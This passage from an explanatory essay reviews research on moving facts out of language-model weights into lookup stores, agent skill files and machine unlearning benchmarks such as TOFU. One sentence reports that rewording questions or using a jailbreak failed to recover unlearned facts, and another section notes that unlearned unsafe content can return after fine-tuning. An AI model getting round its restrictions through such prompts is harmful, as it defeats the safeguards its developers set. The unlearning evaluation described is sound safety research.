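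The drop below the baseline is good evidence that leaving facts out of the loss keeps many of them out of the weights. If CO-LMLM had memorised its training text and also gained a search tool, it would have scored about as well as the ordinary model when the tool was taken away. But part of the drop may come from lack of practice, since a lookup came before almost every date and name in pretraining and the model rarely had to write one unaided.

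Zhao and colleagues tracked how well a model could predict the values returned by lookups while it trained on facts about invented authors. The model soon predicted these values well with the usual loss but never did with the masked loss. This measurement has a similar weakness, because the masked loss gives a model no practice at predicting those values. The model might predict them badly even if it had learned some of the facts from the text that restates them. A stronger test would be to briefly train the model to state other facts without lookups, then check whether it can also state any of the masked facts.

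The score of 33.3 on T-REx also needs explaining. Some answers are easy to guess. For example, one test sentence says that Jaideep Sahni, born in 1968, is an Indian something, and the answer is "actor". The model gets credit if that word is among its first five guesses. Facts that the annotators missed or deliberately left in the text probably account for some of the rest.

On FactScore, the Wikipedia-only CO-LMLM without its store scores 18.7, well above the ordinary model's 10.0, although every other test suggests that it knows less or no more. The reason may be that FactScore measures precision, the share of claims that are true, and not how much a biography tells the reader. A model that makes 40 claims, 4 of them true, scores 10, while one that makes 16 claims, 3 of them true, scores about 19 despite conveying fewer true facts. FactScore penalises short answers, but often only slightly.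 The penalty took less than three points off every score in Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, and nearly eight off one variant of LMLM.

CO-LMLM may have learned to leave specifics to the store and, when lookups are blocked, to write vaguer sentences that are more often true. The ordinary model had practice at producing exact dates and names, most of which it would get wrong for obscure people. Feldman and colleagues do not report how many claims each model made, so this is a guess. The effect is also inconsistent across designs. Without its database, LMLM scored higher than the ordinary model on FactScore at the two smaller sizes and lower at the two larger ones.

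The gain with the store attached is probably real. The 382-million-parameter LMLM made 33.7 claims per biography and the ordinary model made 32.4, so LMLM did not raise its score by making fewer claims.

### Where the lookups go wrong

CO-LMLM often doesn't look facts up when it should. When Feldman and colleagues forced a lookup before every answer, still using the model's own hidden state as the query, scores rose by up to 9.3 points (on T-REx, with a 135-million-parameter model). On PopQA, forcing lookups corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 right ones wrong.

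Of 100 PopQA answers examined, 45 were wrong. In 32 of these, the lookup returned the wrong text. For example, when asked who directed *The Photo*, the model retrieved text about a cinematographer and a photography magazine. In another 12, the model never looked up the attribute the question asked about. When asked who wrote the screenplay for the silent film *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the film's year, genre and director, but not its screenwriter. In the last case, the model failed to use a correct result.

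Some questions had no single right answer. For example, at least five books are called *Rage*, and the store returned the author of a different one from the one used in the test.

Pandey's small models failed mostly when given whole passages, many of which were probably irrelevant. A two-word snippet is hard to misread, so nearly all the difficulty in CO-LMLM is in forming the query and searching. A small core could therefore look up simple facts without much reading skill, but it would still have to know that a film has a screenwriter and that the user asked about one.

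### What the results do not test

The Cornell models have between 124 million and 382 million parameters, well below the billion that Karpathy guessed. Feldman and colleagues tested mainly the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, and nobody has trained the models to follow instructions or to reason at length.

Both groups checked whether leaving facts out had damaged general ability, using five multiple-choice tests of everyday knowledge and language. Among the web-trained models, CO-LMLM averaged 55.1 percent and the ordinary model 55.0. Among the Wikipedia-only models, CO-LMLM averaged 40.6 percent and the ordinary model 41.8. Random guessing scores 30.7 percent. These tests would reveal serious damage, but they include no multi-step mathematics or programming.

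CO-LMLM stores fewer facts in the same number of weights, yet it does no better on these tests than the model that stores more. Karpathy expects a model with less to remember to generalise better, and Zhao and colleagues describe facts as taking up capacity that a model could use for other things. Perhaps any gain appears only in larger models or on harder problems. Until someone trains a CO-LMLM large enough to attempt contest mathematics, this design supports the claim that facts can be moved out of the weights, but provides little evidence about whether doing so improves reasoning.

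Some evidence suggests that training becomes more efficient when a model can look facts up. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a perplexity of 10 means it is as uncertain as if choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. On articles from Simple English Wikipedia, the 360-million-parameter model's perplexity fell from 14.0 to 10.5 when it could look facts up. This calculation leaves out the model's uncertainty about when to look something up, but including it did not change the ranking.

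Further training can also stop CO-LMLM's lookups from working, because the keys in its store are the model's own hidden states, which change with training. If a developer gave CO-LMLM the kind of reinforcement learning that made VibeThinker-3B a strong reasoner, its queries might no longer match the keys, and the developer would have to run the new model over the whole corpus to rebuild them. Feldman and colleagues list this as an open problem. LMLM's database remains usable after the model changes because its queries are text and a separate program matches them.

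### Adding lookups to an existing model

A company that already has a database may not want to pretrain a model from scratch. KARLA, by Crespin and colleagues, starts with an existing Qwen3 model and knowledge base. They sampled facts from the knowledge base and had GPT-5 mini write about 37,000 short encyclopedia-style paragraphs around them, with a query before each fact. They then fine-tuned the model on these paragraphs, leaving the returned values out of the loss. For a random tenth of the queries, they replaced the result with a failure token, which taught the model to fall back on its own memory, something LMLM was not trained to do.

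The table gives scores on PopQA and FactScore for the smallest and largest models. The RAG system puts everything the knowledge base holds about the subject into the context.

| Test and model | Qwen3 alone | KARLA | KARLA with an empty store | RAG from the same base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, 0.6B | 16.4 | 78.6 | 17.7 | 54.5 |
| PopQA, 8B | 27.3 | 80.6 | 27.2 | 58.7 |
| FactScore, 0.6B | 22.8 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 53.1 |
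| FactScore, 8B | 26.4 | 57.3 | 35.9 | 58.2 |

With the store attached, a model 13 times larger scores only two points higher on PopQA, as expected from the counting argument for tools. Crespin and colleagues write that KARLA beats RAG on both tests, but in their results RAG scores slightly higher on FactScore at three of the four model sizes. KARLA did make more claims per biography.

KARLA's PopQA scores are not comparable with CO-LMLM's, because Crespin and colleagues replaced ambiguous names with exact Wikipedia titles, which removes difficulties like that of *Rage*. KARLA also uses short descriptions of each entity, and without them the smallest model's score falls from 78.6 to 56.0. Some descriptions may give the answer away. For example, one that calls a person a Polish painter would answer a question about nationality or profession without any lookup.

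With an empty store, KARLA scores about the same on PopQA as the Qwen3 model it came from. Fine-tuning taught the model to look things up but did not remove the facts it had already memorised, whereas CO-LMLM never learned many of those facts. KARLA is therefore a quick way to make a small model accurate, but it does not produce a core with few facts. On FactScore, the 8-billion-parameter KARLA model with an empty store beats the original by 9.5 points, even though it has no access to new facts. This is another sign that the score depends partly on how a model writes.

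KARLA relies on its store when the store contradicts the model's memory. Crespin and colleagues replaced the facts about 400 entities with those of other entities of the same type, so that Paris might have London's population and area. KARLA's answers matched the altered store on 96.1 percent of questions, and RAG's on 87.3 percent. For the most famous quarter of the entities, RAG fell to 77.8 percent because the model often answered from memory, while KARLA stayed at 95.6 percent.

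KARLA is limited to a fixed list of relations. It can handle a new entity immediately, but a new relation requires more training. In Crespin and colleagues' tests, the model needed several hundred examples of each relation to query it reliably. KARLA also cannot yet chain lookups to answer a multi-hop question. Crespin and colleagues conclude that retrieval cannot simply replace knowledge in the weights, because a model uses what it learned in pretraining to choose the subject and relation to ask about.

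### Memories that nobody can read

Other developers separate knowledge from the rest of the network but keep it as learned numbers. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University. For each token the model processes, Engram uses a fixed formula to turn the last few tokens into row numbers, then fetches the vectors in those rows of a very large table. A gate between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the fetched vectors affect the network's calculation. The lookup happens automatically at every token, so the model doesn't have to request it.

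A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram beat a mixture-of-experts model that had the same size and used the same amount of computation by 3.4 points on MMLU, 5.0 on BIG-Bench Hard and 2.4 on a mathematics test. Cheng and colleagues argue that an ordinary network uses several early layers to recognise that a run of tokens is a familiar name, and that Engram's table frees those layers for harder work. This gives some support to Karpathy's view that memory work gets in the way of reasoning. But the table took over recognising names and stock phrases, which is narrower than storing facts. A short window of recent tokens selects the table's rows, so when the model reaches "was born on", the window may no longer include "Napoleon".

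Smaller test models performed best when the table took 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are idle for any one token. Giving it much more left too few parameters for the rest of the network.

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) divided knowledge by topic. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 broad groups, split each into 16, and repeated this until they had 65,536 narrow groups. Each group has its own block of weights. For a question about Napoleon's birth, the system would find the closest group at each level and attach those groups' blocks to a small "anchor" model, which then answers.

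A 160-million-parameter anchor model that fetched 18 million parameters from a bank of 4.6 billion performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size. The gain was largest for rare facts. On the atomic numbers of the elements that appear least often in the training text, an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model got 17 percent right, while one with about 10 percent more parameters from the bank got 83 percent right.

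Pouransari and colleagues use the ordinary loss without masking any facts. They expect the blocks to store rare facts because each block trains only on similar documents, so unrelated text does not overwrite what it has learned. The anchor can also memorise facts, especially ones that appear in many documents.

This reduces the fast memory a model needs, since a phone can keep the bank in slow storage, but nobody can read an individual fact, such as Napoleon's birthday, in a block. About 49,000 documents share each of the narrowest blocks, so a developer who wanted to change one fact would have to retrain the block or risk losing many others. Feldman and colleagues make the same distinction between such designs and their own CO-LMLM, which searches with vectors but retrieves text.

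Two designs from 2026 attach memory to an already trained model without changing its weights. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) places a separately trained memory network beside a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The network stores its memory in weights, as Engram does. In a sample paragraph about the television series *Brooklyn Nine-Nine*, it predicted many of the names and attributes better than the main model did.

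*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) includes a store of written answers, each with a record of its source, and builds its search query partly from the main model's hidden state, as CO-LMLM does. Because the main model never changes, its hidden states keep matching the keys in the store, which avoids the rebuilding that CO-LMLM would need after further training. But the system searches this store only once, before the answer begins, so it cannot use the store to look up a fact that the model turns out to need halfway through.

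## Which kinds of knowledge are hard to move into a store?

Specific facts about named things are the easiest knowledge to move out of the weights. Common sense, procedures and judgement are harder, because a model needs some of each before a lookup can help it. Many procedures can be written down, and models do better when given the right ones, but small models don't reliably gain as much as large ones. The hardest knowledge to move is what a model needs to recognize that it is missing something.

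### A question about liquid hydrogen

A graduate-level physical chemistry question illustrates the difficulty. A chemist quickly liquefies ordinary hydrogen gas without a catalyst and leaves it at its boiling point in a vented tank that lets in no heat. How much of the liquid is left after 100 hours?

The answer depends on four textbook facts that a store could hold:

- Boiling a mole of liquid hydrogen takes about 900 joules.
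- Hydrogen molecules come in two forms, ortho and para, which differ in how the spins of their two nuclei line up. At room temperature 75 percent are ortho.
- In the cold liquid nearly all of them eventually turn into para, and each mole that converts releases about 1,420 joules.
- Without a catalyst, the ortho share x falls at a rate of 0.0114x² per hour.

After 100 hours the ortho share is 0.75 / (1 + 0.0114 × 0.75 × 100), or about 0.40. Each mole that converts releases enough heat to boil 1,420/900, or 1.58, moles of liquid. Because the liquid shrinks as it boils, the share left in the tank is e^(−1.58 × (0.75 − 0.40)), or about 58 percent, even though no heat gets in from outside.

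A model that has not learned about ortho- and para-hydrogen can look up hydrogen's boiling point and heat of vaporization, note that a tank of liquid hydrogen lets in no heat, and wrongly conclude that all the liquid remains. Each lookup succeeds, and nothing in the results points to a gap. The model cannot search for the energy difference between the two forms of hydrogen if it has not learned that there are two.

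The wording of the question could help a model that lacks the concept. A careful reasoner might wonder why anyone would mention a catalyst, search for catalysts in hydrogen liquefaction, and find the explanation. It might also infer from "how much is left" that some of the hydrogen has boiled, so heat must come from somewhere, and general physics would then be enough to prompt a useful search. A missing concept is most harmful when a request contains no such hints, as when an engineer asks for help designing a tank.

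The table uses the same question to order kinds of knowledge, roughly from the easiest to fetch to the hardest.

| Kind of knowledge | Example from the hydrogen question | What a lookup returns | What the core must already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity facts | The heat needed to boil a mole of hydrogen | A number | The substance and property to ask about |
| Concepts and definitions | Ortho- and para-hydrogen | A short explanation | Enough physics to connect it to heat in the tank |
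| Common sense | Vapour escapes from a vented tank | A sentence, if anybody wrote one | Nearly always the item itself |
| Procedures | Turning a rate into an amount left | A method or worked example | The skill to follow it and adapt it |
| Base rates and judgement | Whether this hydrogen was probably converted before delivery | A figure for some group of cases | A sense of which cases resemble this one |
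| Knowing what to ask | Suspecting a source of heat inside the liquid | Nothing, because there is no query | Some idea that such a source could exist |

### Facts and principles

Zhao and colleagues, who built LMLM, accept that their design covers only the first row well. They write that triples capture only a subset of factual knowledge, and that ordinary RAG suits long or unstructured knowledge better. They also found it hard to choose a format for anything beyond triples. They feared that the annotating model would invent facts if it wrote free questions and answers instead. CO-LMLM later dropped the triples, but its entries are still short.

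Concepts and principles take more words, but people have always put them in textbooks, and a language model can write many of them out. In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024) tried to distil what GPT-4 knew about a topic into a short list of general statements. They had the model write facts that would support the right answer to each of several hundred training questions. They then discarded statements specific to a single question, merged paraphrases, and removed any statement that another one implied. For school science, this cut 20,561 statements to 8,722. They selected up to 1,000 of these that supported the most training answers.

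To test the list, a separate program tried to derive answers to new school science questions, step by step, from sentences in Wikipedia. It got 69.2 percent right with Wikipedia alone, 73 percent with the 1,000 statements added, and 78 percent with all 20,561. The shorter lists of 100 or 500 statements generally made no difference.

Medicine was much harder to condense than school science. By GPT-4o's judgment, the lists of 1,000 statements contained at least one directly useful statement for about 90 percent of the school science questions but only about 70 percent of the medical licensing exam questions. Weir and colleagues estimated that reaching 90 percent would take 940 training questions in school science and 8,953 in medicine. Their medical advisers explained that the exams mostly test specific facts, such as the symptoms of a rare disease, and few general principles.

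This result is fairly good news for a reasoning core. Where a subject has general principles, a short list covers a lot, so a core could keep them in a small share of its weights and leave subjects that consist mostly of specific facts to a store. But applying a principle also takes other facts. As Weir and colleagues point out, showing that a dropped pencil will fall takes both a law of gravity and the fact that a pencil is denser than air, which hardly anyone would think to write down.

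### Cyc and common sense

Douglas Lenat, who with Feigenbaum had estimated that shared knowledge runs to a few million items, spent most of his career trying to write it down. He started the Cyc project in 1984. Its staff entered statements, for example that a person has to be alive to buy something, in a formal logic that a program could reason with. By the 2010s Cyc held tens of millions of these statements. Lenat had hoped it would soon know enough to learn mainly by reading, but people were still entering knowledge by hand decades later.

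Cyc's builders also had to record when each statement applied. They grouped statements into "microtheories", sets that share the same background assumptions, so that "vampires exist" can be true in the set about Dracula and in no other. Weir and colleagues took the name from Cyc.

Even a perfect version of Cyc, the hand-built database of common sense, would make an awkward store for a language model, because a reader needs so much common sense at once. Understanding one sentence about a vented tank takes knowledge of liquids, gases, openings and what people use tanks for, and a separate lookup for each would be far too slow. Models pick up this knowledge easily in pretraining because ordinary text uses it constantly, and Zhao and colleagues chose to leave it in the weights.

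### How models learn procedures

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic reason to doubt that people can write down all their skills. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he argued that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise a face without being able to say how. In an earlier book he worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of each turn should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

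A language model must have learned its procedures from text, at least in pretraining, so somebody wrote them down in some form. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the documents these procedures came from. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of the line between two points. They then estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced each answer.

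Removing a document and retraining the model would measure its influence exactly, but doing this 5 million times is impossible. Ruis and colleagues used an approximation instead:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, L is the loss on the document, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The right-hand part estimates how the weights would shift if the document counted slightly more in training. The left-hand part converts that shift into a change in the answer's log-probability. The estimate of H uses a refinement of K-FAC, the approximation used in the Goodfire edit.

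For factual questions, a document that influenced one answer usually didn't have a similar influence on another. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of these questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger. For mathematical questions it almost never did, even when the researchers found it elsewhere in the sample. The same documents tended to influence the answers to all mathematical questions of a given type, even when the numbers differed. The larger model's top 100 documents for the slope questions always included some with code or a formula for calculating a slope. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, appeared among the most influential about ten times as often as expected by chance.

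Goedecke worries that concrete examples may be essential to learning a technique. The models did seem to learn from worked examples, but no particular set of numbers mattered much. If that holds more widely, a developer can remove specific facts from a training set and keep the reasoning, as long as the worked examples remain, perhaps with invented values.

The finding by Ruis and colleagues may not hold more widely. They chose tasks that the models already got right at least 80 percent of the time, and a document's influence did not generally carry over from one type of mathematics to another. They sampled only a small part of the pretraining data, so they may have missed rare documents containing the answers, though they give reasons to think this is unlikely. They also ignored the influence of later training.

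Later work supports this but doesn't settle the question. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2025 tracing study that found a similar contrast, with knowledge relying on something like memorisation and reasoning on something like generalisation. It also cites evidence that a document can influence a factual answer without stating the fact, by teaching the model what kind of answer to expect. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learned more from ordinary text, code and mathematics if they were first trained on abstract data generated by simple algorithms. That data contains no facts about the world, so models can evidently learn some of the groundwork for reasoning without them.

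### Fetching procedures from a store

Procedures normally end up in a model's weights, but they may not have to stay there. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* by building a store of 32 million procedures. They took a public collection of worked solutions and had a model split each one into smaller questions, each with a summary of about 200 tokens on how to solve it. When a model was given a new problem, they made it start its reasoning by describing a similar, more basic problem, which they used as a search query. They then inserted the best-matching procedures into its reasoning, one for each group of attempts at the problem.

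The table shows GPQA-Diamond scores in percent. For the last two columns, each model made eight attempts, and only four count toward the score. These four were chosen mainly for being short, on the theory that a confident model reasons briefly. Comparing these columns separates the effect of the procedures from the effect of choosing among attempts.

| Model | No retrieval | Web passages from Google | Chosen attempts, no retrieval | Chosen attempts with procedures |
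|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-7B | 43.8 | 45.2 | 48.4 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 42.7 | 38.3 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.9 | 67.8 | 69.9 | 67.4 |

Procedures helped the two smaller models by two to four points and did not help the largest. The gains were much bigger in mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, OpenThinker3-7B rose from 50.6 to 64.6 percent and Qwen3-32B from 59.1 to 76.7, again compared with chosen attempts without retrieval. (Web passages took Qwen3-32B to 76.7 as well, and each AIME has only 30 problems, so these figures are rough.)

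A store of methods may help less on science questions because they also need facts, and the store supplies few of those. Wu and colleagues say that the two overlap, since a procedure can include a theorem along with advice on when to use it. Their store covered the same subjects as the tests, and they tried no model below 7 billion parameters. A one-billion-parameter core might gain more because it has learned fewer methods, or less because it cannot follow them.

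### Written skills for agents

Software companies already move procedures into files. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions for a type of task, often with scripts and reference material, that an agent (a model that acts through tools) can open when needed. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 tasks in areas such as finance, cybersecurity and laboratory science. Each agent tried every task with and without expert-written skills, and an automatic test checked the result. The skills could not contain the answer to the task.

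Giving agents skills raised their average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent across 18 combinations of models and agent software. Natural science gained the most, at 28.8 percentage points, and mathematics the least, at 9.7. Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining already covers mathematics and programming well. Short, focused instructions added about 20 points, while exhaustive documentation added less than one. The skills made agents worse on 13 tasks, for instance by prescribing a complicated method when a simple one would have worked.

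Part of the gain comes from code rather than knowledge. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks that improved most and found that the skills often supplied working scripts with sensible settings. An agent can run such a script without understanding it.

The table compares larger and smaller models from the same companies, all using the same agent software. It gives pass rates in percent.

| Company | Larger model, without → with skills | Gain | Smaller model, without → with skills | Gain |
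|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 51.5 → 67.3 | 15.8 | GPT-5.4 Mini: 29.9 → 41.4 | 11.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 33.8 → 52.8 | 19.0 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: 16.0 → 20.1 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro: 26.9 → 50.1 | 23.2 | V4 Flash: 27.5 → 44.7 | 17.2 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 42.1 → 53.1 | 11.1 | Sonnet 4.6: 33.5 → 47.2 | 13.6 |

In three of the four pairs, the smaller model gained less. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the most room to improve but gained the least of all 18 combinations. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026), which used some of the same tasks, also found larger gains for GPT-5.5 (27 to 36 points) than for DeepSeek V4 Flash (18 to 26).

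Other experiments found the opposite. In *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), a library of skills drawn from GPT-4o's successful runs helped Alibaba's small Qwen models most. With it, the 9-billion-parameter version completed 98.5 percent of tasks in a simulated household, more than GPT-4o. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) also reports larger relative gains for smaller models, though its scoring rewards an agent for making the choices the skill recommends. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), however, found no link between a model's size and how much it benefited from skills that other models had written.

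The difference probably comes from the tasks. Household chores in a simulator follow a few fixed routines, so a good skill is nearly enough to complete them. A SkillsBench task is real professional work that would usually take a specialist more than an hour, and the agent has to adapt the method to the task's data. If the tasks do explain the difference, a core can use a routine from a store but needs ability of its own to apply an expert's method.

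How well a model uses a procedure also depends on how the procedure is written. In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (2026), Google's Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters did best with concise instructions, the 27-billion version did best with detailed ones, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with a level of detail in between. Someone writing a store for a small model therefore could not simply reuse instructions that work for a large one.

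Li and colleagues also had three strong agents write their own skills before starting each task. All three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills. Polanyi's point seems to apply to machines too, since an agent can do a job and still be unable to write useful instructions for it. But the agents also spent effort writing the skill files and sometimes never opened them, so the drop overstates how badly they explain what they can do.

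### Base rates and judgement

A base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the particular case. Suppose a test detects 99 percent of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. If 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has about a 2 percent chance of having it. If 1 in 10 has it, the chance is about 69 percent.

A store can return both base rates, and the calculation is easy, but choosing between them is hard. The lower rate might describe the general population and the higher one people whose symptoms brought them to a clinic, and a real patient may fit neither group exactly. The question may also never mention a base rate, so the model has to work out that it needs one.

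Written guidelines help with such choices. Many hospitals, for instance, have guidelines that tell doctors which patients to treat as high-risk, though these cannot anticipate every patient. How much judgement a small model could get from guidelines is largely unmeasured, partly because judgement is hard to grade. SkillsBench accepts only tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, which excludes work that experts would assess differently.

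### Finding a passage that does not resemble the question

Even when a model correctly decides to look something up, the right passage may look nothing like its question. *BRIGHT*, a 2024 benchmark, tests search programs on such cases. According to *QReason* (2026), matching words or general topic is not enough for *BRIGHT*'s 1,384 questions, which come from fields such as economics, psychology and programming. Answering a programmer's question about a bug, for example, may require a page about the logic behind the code.

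Search programs did badly at first. *BRIGHT* (2024) reports that the best scored 24.3 out of 100 on a measure of how high the right passages rank in the first ten results. Adding a language model's reasoning to the query raised scores, but none reached 30.

Some of this failure came from the answer key. In *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) checked *BRIGHT*'s StackExchange questions and found that a fair number of the passages marked correct were only weakly related to the question. They had experts rebuild the key for 739 questions and split each question into about four points that a good answer must cover. On the resulting benchmark, BRIGHT-Pro, a simple keyword search still did poorly with the original question. It became competitive when a language model read the results and wrote follow-up queries, because the model could supply the terms used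 in the correct passages.

GPT-5-mini and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, which have both learned the vocabulary of many fields, wrote those queries. If the core can't turn "why is my tank losing hydrogen?" into "ortho-para conversion", the search program must. Wu and colleagues used a search model with 8 billion parameters, larger than one of the models it searched for. A developer who relies on the search program for this step has therefore moved some of the knowledge into a second network, where it still takes up weights.

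Agents have the same trouble with written skills. SkillsBench gave agents a folder containing the skills for their task, and finding them was usually not the obstacle. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents with a large general collection. With the task's own skills removed from the collection, Claude passed 38.4 percent of the tasks, only 3.0 points more than with no skills, while Kimi and Qwen scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower than with no skills. Even when the right skills were in the collection, agents often failed to recognise them from their names and descriptions. Weaker models also seemed more likely to follow irrelevant instructions, much as irrelevant passages misled Pandey's small models.

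### How much has to stay in the weights

Lenat and Feigenbaum's estimate gives a rough lower limit on the parameters needed to store common sense. Three million statements of 100 characters each, at about one bit per character of English, come to 300 million bits, or 150 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. That is a small part of the billion that Karpathy guessed. If ordinary training needs a hundred times as many, as the estimate for Wikidata suggests, common sense would take 15 billion parameters, too many for a billion-parameter core. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because ordinary text repeats common sense far more often than it repeats an obscure founding year. Baguettotron's fluency at 321 million parameters also supports the lower figure.

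Procedures are harder to count. Wu and colleagues did not measure how many of their 32 million entries were useful. VibeThinker-3B shows that the methods needed for contest mathematics fit in 3 billion parameters, but part of its shortfall on GPQA-Diamond may come from concepts it lacks and would not look up.

Goedecke stresses how quickly small models have improved. He notes that a 3-billion-parameter Gemma model scores about 65 percent on MMLU, while the original GPT-3, with probably 175 billion parameters, scored about 44. MMLU tests a lot of general knowledge, so better training evidently lets a small model keep more of the knowledge that matters. He still doubts that the most useful models will ever be "super-reasoners with almost no general knowledge at all", because reasoning may depend on concrete facts and because he expects users to keep preferring larger models as long as those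 models are smarter.

The evidence supports his doubt about the bare core but is more favorable to the moderate version. Common sense, general principles and basic methods for one broad field could plausibly fit in a few billion parameters. To look up the right things, the core must also store at least a rough outline of each concept that might matter, and this outline grows with the number of fields it covers. A core for chemists could store the concepts of ortho- and para-hydrogen and look up the numbers. A general assistant of the same size would need a similar outline of medicine, law, engineering and every other field where people use it, and nobody has yet measured how much space such an outline takes.

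## Does deleting a fact from the store remove it from the system?

Deleting an entry removes a fact from the system only if the model never stored the fact in its weights, no other entry repeats it, and the remaining entries do not imply it. In the standard test, models trained to look facts up forgot the deleted ones with no measured loss of other abilities, but the test's design makes all three conditions easy to meet. A rival approach stores facts in the weights and lets a developer switch off whatever the model learned from a particular source. The switched-off facts remain in the weights, but this approach has passed relearning tests that have not yet been run on the lookup models.

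### Why ordinary models forget badly

Unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Retraining without the data would do this perfectly, but retraining a large model for every request is too expensive, so developers adjust the existing weights instead. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the unwanted text, raising the loss until the model no longer predicts that text. Nothing limits how far the loss can rise, so the method can ruin the model.

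Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, slows down as it succeeds. Its loss for a piece of unwanted text is

L = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

NPO multiplies the gradient used in gradient ascent by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the probability that the model now gives the text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. This factor is 1 at the start, when r is 1, and approaches zero as the text becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the factor falls to one half once r reaches about 1/59,000.

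Both methods have to change weights that the model also uses for other things. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on 20,000 short stories plus 100 others, each repeated 128 times so that the models memorised them. In a second version, they added random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then searched for the neurons responsible for the memorised text and switched them off. One search method removed the random strings well with little damage to the model, but was less effective on the natural stories. The other damaged the model in both cases, more so with the natural stories. They also proved that, in a simplified network, training tends to memorise ordinary text using the features that already serve general language.

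Unlearning tends to damage related knowledge. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) used NPO and gradient ascent to unlearn single Wikipedia articles. The model lost facts from similar articles about as fast as from the target article.

Isolated facts may be the hardest to remove. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports that, before unlearning, models recalled a fact more easily if it had many strong connections to other facts (average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). After a form of gradient ascent, the correlation became negative in all eight combinations of subject and model, ranging from −0.14 to −0.25. Well-connected facts share weights with many others on the deletion list, so each step of unlearning affects them again. The negative correlations are weak, but they suggest that an obscure person's birthplace could outlast better-connected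 facts.

A model can also regain facts that seemed to be gone when it was tested with questions. In an experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent cut the accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B from 78.90 percent to zero. Rewording the questions or using a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions) recovered almost nothing. Further training then restored accuracy to 78.21 percent.

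*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that recovered forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless text that didn't contain it. *BLUR* (2025) warns that a customer who fine-tunes an unlearned model for an ordinary purpose could accidentally undo the unlearning.

Newer methods have reduced the problem but not solved it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that its method allows less recovery than an earlier one when both start from the same level of forgetting. With both the method in *BLADE* (2026) and a strong competitor, one pass of retraining on the deleted material still undid some of the forgetting. Even a model that had never seen the material would learn something from that pass, so relearning tests are most informative when researchers also test a model retrained without the data.

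How thoroughly a model forgets can also depend on the order in which it was trained. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same material in six different orders, then made each resulting model unlearn one wording of an unsafe reply. Two of the models also became less likely to give the same reply in other words, while the other four forgot only the targeted wording. Unlearning by adjusting weights may therefore give different results in two models that learned the same things.

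### What TOFU measures

The standard benchmark is *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning). Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built it by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors from preset details such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs, and write 20 questions and answers about each. Pretraining data could not have included these authors, so an experimenter knows exactly where a model learned about them.

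The experimenter fine-tunes one model on all 4,000 questions and answers. A second model, the retain model, trains on the same set minus the entries for the 2, 10 or 20 authors chosen for deletion. The experimenter applies an unlearning method to the first model and checks how closely it then resembles the retain model.

The comparison uses a truth ratio for each question about a deleted author:

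R = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded right answer

Each probability is adjusted for answer length. The right answer is reworded because fine-tuning makes the original wording unusually likely. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and the wrong ones 0.05 on average, R is 0.25, which suggests that the model still retains the fact.

Forget quality is the p-value from a test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retain model's. It is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models behaved alike. A low value means the test detects a difference between them, and researchers usually treat a value above 0.05 as a pass.

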